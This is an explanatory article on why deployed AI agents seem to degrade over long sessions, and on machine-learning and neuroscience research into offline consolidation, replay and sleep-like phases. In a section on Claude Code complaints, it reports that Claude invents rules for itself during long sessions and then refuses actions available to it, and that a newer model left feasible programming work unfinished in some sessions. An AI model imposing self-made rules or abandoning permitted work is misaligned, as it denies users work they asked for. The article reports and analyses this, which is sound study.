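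On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, after weeks of testing had found no harm, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

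The other change, on 26 March, had an effect that looked much more like ageing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each choice. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic decided to delete older reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug deleted it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and became forgetful and repetitive. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* wondered whether long contexts were to blame.

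Starting a fresh session would have helped only until that session had also been idle for an hour. Anthropic fixed the fault permanently by correcting the code on 10 April. The fault came from a clean-up of the agent's history after idle time, so offline maintenance can damage an agent if it discards the wrong things.

The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a similar step, taken while the company investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI moved its employees onto the same setup as customers and planned extra tests across its combinations of hardware.

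A more recent complaint, that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished, may involve text that builds up during long work. An Anthropic representative responded in November 2026. According to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, he said that Claude sometimes writes rules for itself during a long session and then applies them so strictly that it refuses actions available to it. Users can ask it to review and cancel the rules. If this explanation is right, revising the agent's notes or clearing its context could help.

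The published figures do not test that explanation, because they compare two different models. The same report cites Anthropic's finding that a new model, Mythos 5.2, left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, against 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. To detect ageing, Anthropic would need to measure whether the same model stops early more often as a session goes on.

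### Why these cases give no rates

Provider investigations can establish causes because engineers can reverse a change and see whether the fault disappears. But these investigations cannot show how often hosted models get worse. They usually begin when enough users complain, so faults that few people notice may never be documented. Providers also choose what to publish, and Anthropic says it shared more technical detail in 2025 than it usually does. Its 16% figure measures misrouted requests rather than wrong answers.

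Other public records are less informative. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that some workflows with several agents had regressed after a product redesign, without giving a failure rate (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*). Counting notices on a provider's status page wouldn't show how often answers get worse, because "degraded performance" can mean that requests returned errors, as it does in Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

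### Eight months of assisted software development

A user who logs every operation can calculate a failure rate, at least for a single project. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes the development of a simulation program with Claude Code from January to August 2026. The program has 633,446 lines of code, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent had to rely on compaction and stored notes. During this period, Helwig and the agent built a memory system that searches past documents and conversations and inserts relevant notes into the agent's context.

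Helwig describes four kinds of memory failure. Compaction could keep a plan but lose the reasons for it. The agent proposed work that already existed. Adding more notes to prevent this filled the context with irrelevant text. The memory software could also break without anyone noticing, so the agent and its operator would keep trusting it.

Early on, three consecutive sessions each proposed building a subsystem that the program already had. The design documents were in the agent's context every time, so retrieving them again would not have helped. The problem stopped after Helwig required the agent to consult an inventory before proposing new infrastructure and added automatic warnings against rebuilding. He introduced both during the same period of ordinary development, so he cannot say how much either contributed.

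From 2 July, Helwig logged every run of the small programs, called hooks, that operate the memory system. By 30 August, 85 of 78,933 runs had failed, or about 0.1%. The causes were ordinary software faults:

- 34 failures came from a database search fault and from programs competing for access to the database.
- 20 came from text encoding on Windows.
- 17 occurred while the system was saving material from a session.
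- 14 came from control characters in stored text.

All but one of the 85 failures occurred in the first three weeks. The memory software therefore failed less often over time, the opposite of ageing, mostly because Helwig and the agent fixed the bugs. The log doesn't count mistakes in the agent's code or decisions, which could have become more or less common over the same months.

Eleven automatic health checks run at the start of each session. They test, for example, whether the stored material is up to date, the files are intact, the search model responds, and all the expected hooks ran. Each hook writes a log entry before it starts work, so a missing entry shows that a hook has stopped running. The checks use fixed rules and don't rely on a language model to judge the health of its own memory.

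Logging also showed that the backup search model was unusable. The system's search represents each piece of text as a list of 1,024 numbers, but the backup produced lists of 768. The memory system rejected these lists every time, after spending about 18 seconds loading the model. A health check now compares the two lengths when someone configures a backup.

Helwig also reports that, over ten days, the system inserted no irrelevant notes on 54 prompts that didn't need notes. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the detector that classifies those prompts also stops the system from searching for notes. On the other 14 prompts, the system inserted notes three times. Helwig judged all three relevant, but two were responses to automatic messages that nobody would read.

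The memory system includes a form of offline consolidation. At the end of each session, it extracts decisions and failed approaches from the transcript, and the agent and Helwig then choose which to keep. They kept 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 failed approaches. Helwig never ran the project without the memory system for a comparable period, and newer models arrived during the eight months, so the record cannot show whether this selection improved the agent's work. Customer results reported for Anthropic's "dreaming" feature also need a comparison with results obtained without the feature.

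More elaborate notes could even make an agent worse. Helwig cites a study of 391 sessions in another project over about a month, which concluded that accumulated rules and longer contexts had reduced performance. The researchers' remedy was a minimal log.

Helwig has published a plan for an experiment on his own system. For 14 days, the system would stop inserting notes but record what it would have inserted. He and the agent would separately count the sessions in which the agent starts to rebuild something that already exists, then compare the rate with the previous 14 days. Two or more such sessions without the notes, and fewer with them, would count as evidence that the notes help. With so few events, chance or a change in the work could easily explain a difference. AgingBench and other benchmarks instead test for memory failures under controlled conditions.

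## Theories of why a learning system might need an offline phase

Arguments for an offline phase come from machine learning, neuroscience and reliability engineering. Each is based on something that gets worse as a system works or learns, and a process that would reverse it. Showing that the process requires a pause in operation takes a further argument.

### Interference between tasks

Networks forget because they use the same weights for different tasks. A linear model with two weights shows this. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that in task A the correct answer to the input (1, 1) is 2. The weights (1, 1) give that answer. In task B the correct answer to the input (1, 0) is 3, but the same weights give 1.

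Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. For this model, one step on task B is:

change in weights = η × (error on B) × x_B

Here x_B is the input for task B, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If η is 0.5, the step adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0), and the weights become (2, 1). The answer on B improves from 1 to 2, but the answer on A, which was correct, rises from 2 to 3. In general:

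change in the answer on A = η × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B)

The last term is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two inputs and adds the results. It measures how much the inputs overlap, and here it is 1. If B's input were (1, −1), the dot product would be 0 and the step would not change the answer on A.

The weights (3, −1) give the right answer on both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't find them. If training instead alternates between the tasks and fits each one exactly in turn, the error on A after each turn on B is 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, halving every round. This requires training on A's examples again, but the system doesn't have to go offline to do it.

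*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for linear models with many weights. After one pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when their inputs lie at intermediate angles, such as the 45° in the example, and there is none if the angles are all 0° or 90°. When a model meets many tasks once each, an unlucky sequence can make it forget almost everything. If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or at random, even the worst-case forgetting falls towards zero. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian detector trains through morning, noon, evening and night, and the daily return of earlier conditions acts as replay. The proofs assume that a single set of weights can solve every task, so they do not cover concept drift.

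Networks with more than one layer can forget even when the tasks' inputs don't overlap. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) constructs two tasks whose inputs are at right angles to each other. A linear model trained on one and then the other forgets nothing, but a two-layer linear network can forget, because both tasks use the same second layer and training on one can change the network's output on the other.

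Replay has limits, whether it happens during operation or in a separate phase. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, prove that replaying samples from an old task can make a linear model forget more of that task, and find similar behaviour in a neural network. A few samples may not represent the whole task, so fitting them can move the weights further from values that work for the rest of the task. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that even a model that replays all its old data can forget a task if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs that task's signal.

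### A fast memory that teaches a slow one

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) uses interference to explain why the brain has two memory systems. People with severe damage to the hippocampal system struggle to form new memories of events. They also lose memories from before the damage, sometimes going back 15 years or more, but keep older ones. In two experiments, rats that received hippocampal lesions within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while those that received them after a longer delay remembered much more. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

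McClelland and colleagues used a simulated network to show how storing new memories directly in the neocortex could disrupt existing knowledge. The network had already learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, when they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they too could swim and not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones slowed learning about penguins but caused only slight interference.

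In their theory, the hippocampus can store experiences quickly without interference because its patterns for different memories overlap little. Each time it reinstates a memory in the neocortex, the connections there change only slightly. These small changes also limit the effect of any one unrepresentative experience. A learner that revised its whole idea of birds after each sighting would conclude from one penguin that birds cannot fly, whereas a slow learner averages over many birds.

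The theory requires two memory systems and interleaved learning, but not necessarily sleep. The penguin simulation, for example, has no sleep phase. McClelland and colleagues suggest that reinstatement happens during sleep, rehearsal and reminiscence, and when a task calls for the memory. They describe new material as "interleaved with ongoing exposure" to examples of what the system already knows. McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, also describe replay as interleaved with ongoing experience.

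A pause could still be necessary if the slow system cannot process replay and new input at the same time. This is plausible for a brain, which has to use many of the same neurons for both. Software can avoid the conflict by training a separate copy of the model.

The 1995 paper cites recordings from rats in which hippocampal neurons that had fired together during exploration did so again while the animals rested or slept. They had not fired together during sleep before the exploration. At the time, there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. Reactivation in the hippocampus is now well established, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether detailed memories of events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

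### Unlearning false memories

Another theory is that an offline phase should weaken some memories instead of replaying them. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) studied a network whose units are each in state +1 or −1. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two units that have the same state in that pattern and weakens the connection between any two that differ. When the network starts from part of a stored pattern, its units update until they settle, ideally on the whole pattern.

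Storing several memories also creates spurious ones. If the network learns "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where grey resembles black and white equally, it may settle on "Walter, grey", which it was never taught. The network also recalls some real memories much more easily than others.

Hopfield and colleagues' remedy is to start the network in a random state, let it settle, and apply the learning rule in reverse at a small fraction of its usual strength. The network can be pictured as rolling downhill in a landscape where each stable pattern is the bottom of a valley. Deep valleys tend to be wide, so the most random starts end in them. Each unlearning step makes the valley where the network settled shallower, so the widest valleys are made shallower most often. In their simulation of 32 units, each unlearning step was 1% as strong as the step that stored a memory. Before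 unlearning, the most accessible of the five stored memories was three times as accessible as the least. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made the spurious memories less accessible. Too much unlearning would destroy the real memories too.

Crick and Mitchison (1983), in *The function of dream sleep*, independently proposed that the brain does something similar during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They argued that an overloaded network may produce bizarre associations, return the same few states whatever the input, or respond to signals it should ignore. On their account, random stimulation from the brain stem triggers these unwanted patterns during REM sleep, and a reverse learning mechanism weakens them.

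This theory gives a direct reason to disconnect a system from its inputs. The random activity has to reveal the patterns that the network falls into without input. If the inputs stayed on, the network would often settle on memories that matched them, and unlearning would weaken those memories instead. Crick and Mitchison would also turn off the outputs, which would keep an animal from acting out its dreams. An engineer could do both by running the process on a disconnected copy of the system.

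Limiting the strength of each connection, as Parisi (1986) did in *A memory which forgets*, can also prevent overload during normal operation. With a suitable limit, new patterns gradually replace old ones and the network never reaches total confusion, but it remembers only recent patterns. Hopfield and colleagues tried limiting connection strengths and found that unlearning was better at making memories equally accessible and suppressing spurious ones. *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories* reports that unlearning substantially increases how much such a network can store.

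The simulations support the mathematics of unlearning but are weak evidence about dreams. Crick and Mitchison described their theoretical background as tentative and idealised, and said it remained to be seen how well reverse learning works in more realistic networks.

### Scaling connections back down

According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, described by Tononi and Cirelli (2014) in *Sleep and the Price of Plasticity*, learning while awake strengthens connections between neurons throughout the brain, and sleep brings their total strength back down. Without this reduction, the stronger connections would continue to use more energy, make signals harder to distinguish from noise, and leave less room for further learning.

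Weakening every connection by the same proportion can remove noise while preserving what the brain has learned. Suppose a neuron has a useful connection of strength 10 and an accidental one of strength 2, and connections weaker than 1.5 have no effect. Halving both leaves strengths of 5 and 1, so only the useful connection still works.

Much of the evidence fits the theory that synapses grow during waking and shrink during sleep. *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* summarises studies in flies and mice in which excitatory synapses became larger and more numerous after long waking, then declined during sleep. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* cites microscope work by de Vivo and colleagues in which about 80% of cortical synapses shrank during sleep.

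However, researchers still disagree about how sleep changes the connections between neurons. According to *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, several studies found that non-REM sleep strengthens synapses, and others found that lack of sleep reduces the number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive many synapses. Some of the disagreement may come from how these connections are measured. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* points out that a count of spines ignores their size, and that some spines form no working synapse.

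The mechanism is uncertain too. The hypothesis links the weakening of synapses to slow-wave activity, the large, slow brain waves of deep sleep. *Slow-wave sleep drives sleep-dependent renormalization of synaptic AMPA receptor levels* found that deep sleep in rats lowered the levels of a receptor that helps determine a synapse's strength, but the size of the decrease was not linked to slow-wave activity.

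*The Sleeping Brain* (2023), an essay by proponents of the hypothesis, argues that disconnection must be essential to whatever sleep does. A sleeping animal cannot watch for danger, so if the brain could do the same work while awake, animals would probably have evolved to do so. This argument is reasonable for animals, which have only one brain, but a computer system can have a spare that keeps working while the other is offline.

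Networks can also scale down their weights while they learn, commonly through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, a weight that nothing reinforces falls to about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. But recent experience determines which weights get reinforced, so weight decay would erode the English of the phone keyboard that trains only on Spanish. Proponents of synaptic homeostasis make a similar point about waking, when the brain's inputs reflect only its current situation. For the keyboard, however, mixing some English into the training would solve the problem without an offline phase.

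### When periodic renewal helps

Reliability theory makes no assumptions about memory or learning. It asks whether returning a system to its initial state makes it more likely to finish its work, and the answer depends on whether the hazard rises with age. Suppose the probability that a system runs for t hours without failing is:

S(t) = exp(−(t/100)^k)

The hazard rises with time if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1. For any k, the chance of surviving 100 hours is exp(−1), or about 37%. If an operator renews the system after 50 hours, it has to survive two fresh runs of 50 hours, so its chance of reaching 100 hours is S(50) squared. The table also shows its chance if it is renewed every 10 hours.

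| k | Hazard | One run of 100 hours | Two runs of 50 hours | Ten runs of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1 | Constant | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | Falls | 37% | 24% | 4% |

Renewal does harm when the hazard falls over time, because it returns the system to its riskiest period. For example, an agent might make most of its mistakes while it is still learning how a codebase works. If it restarts with an empty context window, it has to learn the codebase again.

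The calculation also assumes that renewal takes no time or resources and never goes wrong. If each renewal has a 5% chance of ruining the work, then with k = 2 the best plan is four runs of 25 hours, which succeeds about 67% of the time. Ten runs of 10 hours succeed only 57% of the time, even though the hazard within each run is lower.

If the hazard is constant within every task, renewal makes no difference, but pooling data from easy and hard tasks can still produce an estimate of k below 1, as explained earlier.

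Software rejuvenation, the practice of restarting programs on a schedule, applies this theory. Suppose a program fails to release 0.1 GB of memory every hour and has 12 GB to spare. It would crash after 120 hours, but a nightly restart prevents this by freeing the memory. The restart doesn't repair the fault, so the program immediately starts losing memory again.

Scheduled restarts could help an agent whose context has filled with errors, though they cannot improve a frozen model's weights. A restart also discards useful information, which consolidation is meant to keep. But consolidation counts as renewal only if it removes whatever was raising the hazard. If a wrong note survives consolidation, the agent starts its next run with the same problem.

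### Whether consolidation has to be offline

The main objection to a separate phase is that a system can interleave old and new material as it learns. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) does this by adding a second term to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on replayed examples

The loss measures the model's error, and λ sets how much weight the old material gets, so every update takes account of both old and new material. In a small experiment, a language model was trained in turn to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition with three-digit inputs. Replaying examples that the model itself had generated eliminated forgetting without a separate consolidation phase.

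*Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of replay while a language model trains on new text, based on the difference between the model's loss on replay examples and the original model's loss on them. This substantially reduced forgetting compared with training without replay. The method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the replay examples, so it may miss forgotten skills that those examples don't cover.

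These results show that learning and replay can happen in the same phase. They don't establish whether a system should do either while it is serving users, and there are practical reasons to wait until it is offline.

One reason is that an offline phase can use computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Suppose a company's chips run at 90% of capacity for 12 hours of the day and 20% for the other 12, at night. The chips then have eight times as much spare capacity at night as during the day, so replay at night adds little to the cost. This argument is weaker for a service with users in every time zone, or for a company that rents chips only when it needs them.

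Training can also slow down responses. If a training step takes three seconds on the chips that answer requests, a request that arrives at a random moment during the step waits 1.5 seconds on average. Training on a second set of chips removes this delay but costs more.

The strongest reason for an offline phase is that it lets the operator test changes before anyone relies on them. If a model updates itself 10,000 times a day while in use, the operator cannot run a full set of tests after each update, and users may get a version that has just lost an old skill. If the operator instead collects the updates into one new version each night, they can decide whether to release it after a single round of tests. The old version can keep serving users in the meantime, so testing delays the changes but does not interrupt the service. The drawback is that the system may keep repeating a mistake it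 could have learned from on Monday morning until the new version passes its tests.

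## Experiments on forgetting and on replay

In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network sums that involve 1, and then sums that involve 2. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. In 1995, Robins examined two remedies. One was rehearsal, an early name for replay. The other, pseudorehearsal, needs no old examples. Before the new training starts, the experimenter feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and uses these pairs in place of the old data. Because the pairs record what the network did before the new training, training on them helps preserve its behaviour.

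### How researchers measure forgetting

In the standard test, researchers divide a dataset into tasks that the network meets one after another. A common choice is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. After each task, the researchers test it on every task so far and record the results in an accuracy matrix. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

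| After training on | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | | |
| B | 60% | 90% | |
| C | 40% | 70% | 92% |

The forgetting on a task is its best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy. Task A lost 95 − 40 = 55 points and task B lost 90 − 70 = 20, so the forgetting score, which is the average, is 37.5 points. Task C doesn't count, because no training came after it. If a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task k, and there are T tasks, then:

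forgetting = average over all j < T of [ highest a(k, j) for k < T − a(T, j) ]

A network that never learned anything gets a perfect forgetting score of 0 because it has nothing to forget, so researchers also report the average final accuracy, which is 67.3% here. Loss of plasticity would appear along the diagonal of the matrix as first results that get steadily worse on tasks of equal difficulty.

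Final accuracy is easier to interpret when compared with that of the same network trained on the tasks in sequence without protection against forgetting, and with that of the network trained on all the data at once (joint training). In the hardest version of the MNIST test, the network must choose among all ten digits without being told which pair an image comes from. An unprotected network scores about 19.5% on this version, roughly what it would get by recognising only the last two digits it was trained on.

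### Stored and generated examples

In the simplest form of replay, the system keeps a buffer of real examples from each earlier task. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, measured how the benefit depends on buffer size. They used iCaRL, a replay method that stores images whose average resembles the average of their class. Accuracy on MNIST was 53.4% with 50 stored images, 76.9% with 200, 90.6% with 1,000 and 92.9% with 2,000, against 98.0% for joint training. A buffer with about 3% of the dataset therefore prevented most of the loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy was 62.9% with 2,000 stored images, against 72.4% for joint training.

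A small buffer has to represent a lot of missing data. In another of their tests, Tadros and colleagues kept 0.75% of the old images, or about 45 of each digit, and gave them extra weight:

total loss = (1/N) × loss on new task + (1 − 1/N) × loss on old examples

By the fifth task, about 360 old images carry 80% of the weight and about 12,000 new ones carry the rest, so each old image counts roughly 133 times as much as a new one. If the 45 sevens among the old images are unusually neat, the network may learn to recognise only neat sevens.

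Storage also creates legal and practical problems. A hospital may have to delete patients' scans after a study ends, and a phone maker may have promised not to keep customers' photographs. Generative replay avoids keeping the originals. Shin and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). They train an image classifier alongside a generator that produces new images like those in the training data. When a new task begins, the old generator produces imitations of earlier images, and the old classifier labels them. A new generator and a new classifier then train on these imitations mixed with real images from the new task.

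Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, report that generative replay prevents forgetting on toy problems, even in the version where the network must choose among all the classes it has met. Larger problems are harder. As Tadros and colleagues point out, the generator has to become more complex as the tasks accumulate, because it must be able to reproduce everything the system has learned. (A generator may also memorise some of its training images, so replacing the buffer doesn't guarantee privacy.)

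Errors can accumulate too, because each generator learns the old tasks from its predecessor's imitations. Suppose each generator makes 5% of the remaining good examples unrecognisable. After ten generators, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) are still usable. The classifier's mistakes are passed on in the same way. If it labels a badly drawn 4 as a 9, its successor learns that this is a 9. A buffer of real images doesn't have this problem, because replaying the images doesn't change them.

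### Noise that keeps spiking networks stable

Some offline phases contain only noise. Researchers have tried these mostly on spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses when their input passes a threshold. Such networks suit low-power chips, partly because they can learn by local rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. But local rules can be unstable. If a connection strengthens whenever both ends are active, the two ends will be active together more often, which strengthens the connection further.

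*Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep* (Watkins, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in a spiking network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The network learned visual features without labels and could rebuild images from them. The features were reasonable at first, but they kept growing stronger until the units fired continuously and the features became meaningless.

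The researchers solved the problem by interrupting the images with periods of random noise that slowly rose and fell in strength, like the slow waves of deep sleep, without changing the learning rule. Since noise contains no pattern to learn, a unit that responds to it makes the reconstruction worse, and the rule weakens that unit's feature until the unit stops responding. With the same starting weights and learning rate, the network that received noise remained stable, and its reconstructions were still improving when limits on computing power ended the experiment.

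Watkins and colleagues do not report an accuracy score or network size. They inserted the noise throughout training, which showed that it prevents the instability, but they did not test whether it can rescue a network that has already failed. They also did not try steady noise, so the slow rhythm may not matter. The non-spiking version of their network avoids the instability by rescaling every feature to a standard length. A local rule cannot do this because rescaling uses information from the whole weight matrix, so the spiking version uses the noise phase instead.

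Massey, Hubin and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Based Homeostatic Regularization for Stabilizing Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, measured the effect on accuracy. Their network of 475 units learned to distinguish triangles, circles, squares and crosses in noisy images of 15 by 15 pixels. During its sleep phases the images stopped, internal noise made the units fire, and each weight moved towards a target:

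new weight = target × (old weight / target)^λ

For example, if the target is 1 and λ is 0.9, a weight of 8 falls to about 6.5 and a weight of 2 falls to about 1.9. Stronger connections lose more than weaker ones, but their order of strength stays the same.

Average accuracy was 94.9% with sleep and 43.2% without it, while random guessing would give 25%. The comparison favoured sleep because the weights in the network without it had no size limit, only a rule that they could not change sign, and they grew explosively. On benchmarks similar to MNIST, sleep lasting 10–20% of the training time also helped the network with local learning rules, but it gave no measurable benefit to a spiking network trained by a form of gradient descent. Since nearly all deployed systems learn by gradient descent, the case for using noise to stabilise them is weak.

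### Recovering old tasks during sleep

Noise can also help restore a task that later training has damaged. González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* with a simulation of 800 neurons in the cortex and thalamus. The simulation could switch between waking activity and the slow oscillations of deep sleep.

They taught the network a sequence by stimulating five groups of ten neurons in the order A, B, C, D, E, once every second. To test recall, they stimulated only A and checked whether the other groups followed in approximately the right order. Then they taught the same neurons the reverse sequence, from E to A. After 400 seconds of reverse training, recall of the original sequence had dropped to its level before any training.

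In the main experiment, the reverse training stopped after 300 seconds and the network then slept without any stimulation. During sleep, fragments of both sequences replayed spontaneously, often within the same slow wave, and recall of both improved afterwards. Many pairs of neurons that had excited each other kept a strong connection in only one direction, so some neurons came to serve mainly the forward sequence and others mainly the reverse. The number of working two-way connections fell to about 15% of its post-training level.

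González and colleagues also tried training that alternated between the two sequences. Sleep worked at least as well and did not need the original stimuli. But sleep can replay only what remains in the weights, so it cannot restore the original sequence once reverse training has erased it. A system that relies on sleep therefore has to pause for it before new training erases the old skill, and its operator would need to know how fast that skill is disappearing.

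Tadros and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, adapted the idea for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent. After each new task, their sleep phase works as follows:

1. They switch every unit to a simple on-or-off response and rescale the weights so that noise can activate the network.
2. They feed in random pixels. Each pixel is more likely to be on if it was bright, on average, in past training images.
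3. Whenever a unit turns on, they strengthen its connections from units that were on and weaken its connections from units that were off.
4. After many repetitions, they restore the normal units and scaling.

Sleep requires no old data except the average brightness of each pixel. A tiny network that learned two pairs of 10 × 10 images shows how sleep can recover a task. When the images shared more than 12 pixels, training on the second pair made the network forget the first. Sleep restored the first pair for overlaps of up to about 16 pixels. It made the pixels found only in the old images inhibit the new labels, so the network no longer gave an old image a new label.

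The main experiments used larger networks. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, or about 2.4 million weights in all. The table shows the average accuracy on all ten classes after five tasks. Fashion MNIST consists of images of clothing.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no protection | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Sleep after each task | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
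| Replay of 0.75% of old data | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| Replay and sleep | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Joint training | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

Sleep recovered part of what the network had lost, so the weights must still have held information about tasks the network appeared to have forgotten. On MNIST, though, storing 45 images of each digit worked far better than sleep. On CIFAR-10, sleep worked slightly better than a small buffer of stored images, and combining the two worked much better than either alone.

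Sleep adds little when the buffer is larger. It raised iCaRL's accuracy on MNIST by 16.5 points when the buffer held 50 images, but made no real difference when it held 2,000. Sleep also did not improve replay when the two tasks were the full MNIST and Fashion MNIST datasets.

Restoring accuracy on an old task can also reduce accuracy on the newest one. Tadros and colleagues split a set of photographs of 200 bird species into two tasks of 100 species each. Sleep raised the network's accuracy on the first task from 5.3% to 63.2% but lowered it on the second from 95.4% to 45.4%. Average accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 54.3%, a small gain for a user who meets all the species equally often.

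Orthogonal Weight Modification protects a network from forgetting without old data or a pause in learning. It restricts each update to directions that should not disturb earlier tasks. In the same experiments it reached 77.0% on MNIST, well above sleep alone, but did worse than sleep on CIFAR-10.

The sleep phase also relies on old data more than it appears to. The researchers chose its thresholds and scaling factors with an automated search that maximised performance on the training set, which presumably included the earlier tasks. An operator who had deleted the old data could not run that search. The sleep phase also takes about as much computation as training on another task. When the researchers added it to iCaRL, the system reached the same accuracy on MNIST with about four fewer of the ten passes through each task's data, which would save less computation than the sleep phase uses.

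### Periodic and continuous replay

In *SIESTA*, Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) built a system that replays stored examples only while offline. They tested it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They first trained the network, which has about 5.5 million weights, on 100 categories and then gave it the other 900 in order.

While awake, SIESTA compresses each new image, stores it and makes a quick adjustment to the last layer of the network. That layer holds one list of numbers per category, which is a running average of the images seen so far:

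new average = (count × old average + new image) / (count + 1)

The tenth image of a goldfish therefore counts for a tenth of the goldfish average. This update changes only the goldfish average, so it cannot overwrite other categories, but it also cannot improve the features that the rest of the network extracts. SIESTA improves those features during sleep. After every 120,000 images or so, it stops taking new ones and trains most of the network on stored images from all the categories seen so far.

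Harun and colleagues compared their method with REMIND, an earlier method that stores images in the same compressed form but replays some of them with every new image. They gave both methods the same pre-trained network and 11.53 million updates each, where an update is one training pass on one image. They also tested ER, which replays uncompressed images while it learns. The table shows how often the correct category was among the network's top five guesses.

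| Method | Replay | Categories in order | Images shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Continuous | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| REMIND | Continuous | 74.3% | 79.5% |
| SIESTA | During sleep only | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Joint training from scratch reached 83.3%. A network that replayed periodically did at least as well, while continuous replay fell at least 9 points short of that figure.

Timing can't explain all of SIESTA's 9.3-point lead over REMIND on ordered categories. SIESTA also led by 3.9 points on shuffled images, which cause little forgetting because old and new categories arrive mixed together. Another cause may be the learning rate, which SIESTA raises and then lowers over each sleep. A fairer test of timing would run the same method on both schedules and change nothing else.

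The comparison with ER comes closer to isolating the effect of a separate phase. When Harun and colleagues made SIESTA store uncompressed images, as ER does, it scored 71.9%, still 8 points higher than ER. This suggests that a separate phase helps, although the two methods still differ in how they train.

Replaying in a separate phase also used the hardware more efficiently. On the same graphics processor, SIESTA learned the 900 categories in 2.4 hours, while REMIND took 8.1. SIESTA can process stored images in large batches, and it doesn't have to stop for replay each time an image arrives.

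SIESTA's accuracy depends heavily on how many images it can store. It fell from 83.6% to 70.1% when SIESTA could keep only 130,000 compressed images. Those images took up about 0.22 GB, so its normal 2 GB buffer has room for about 1.2 million, or nearly the whole dataset. Compression lets photographs fit in little space, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted their pictures deleted.

SIESTA also matched joint training only when neither network used data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the images. With augmentation, SIESTA reached 87.0%, but the jointly trained network did significantly better.

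Harun and colleagues varied how often the system slept, with 1.28 million updates per sleep. The average gain from a sleep was 2.3 points after 50 new categories, 4.3 after 100 and 6.2 after 150. The gain per category was almost the same, so the larger gains mostly reflect a longer wait between sleeps. But the system that slept every 50 categories ended its sleeps with lower accuracy than the one that slept every 100, despite twice as many updates in total. The researchers suspect that frequent sleep disturbs the weights and gradually erodes old knowledge. Longer sleeps improved accuracy, with diminishing returns.

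### Forgetting when an agent keeps every experience

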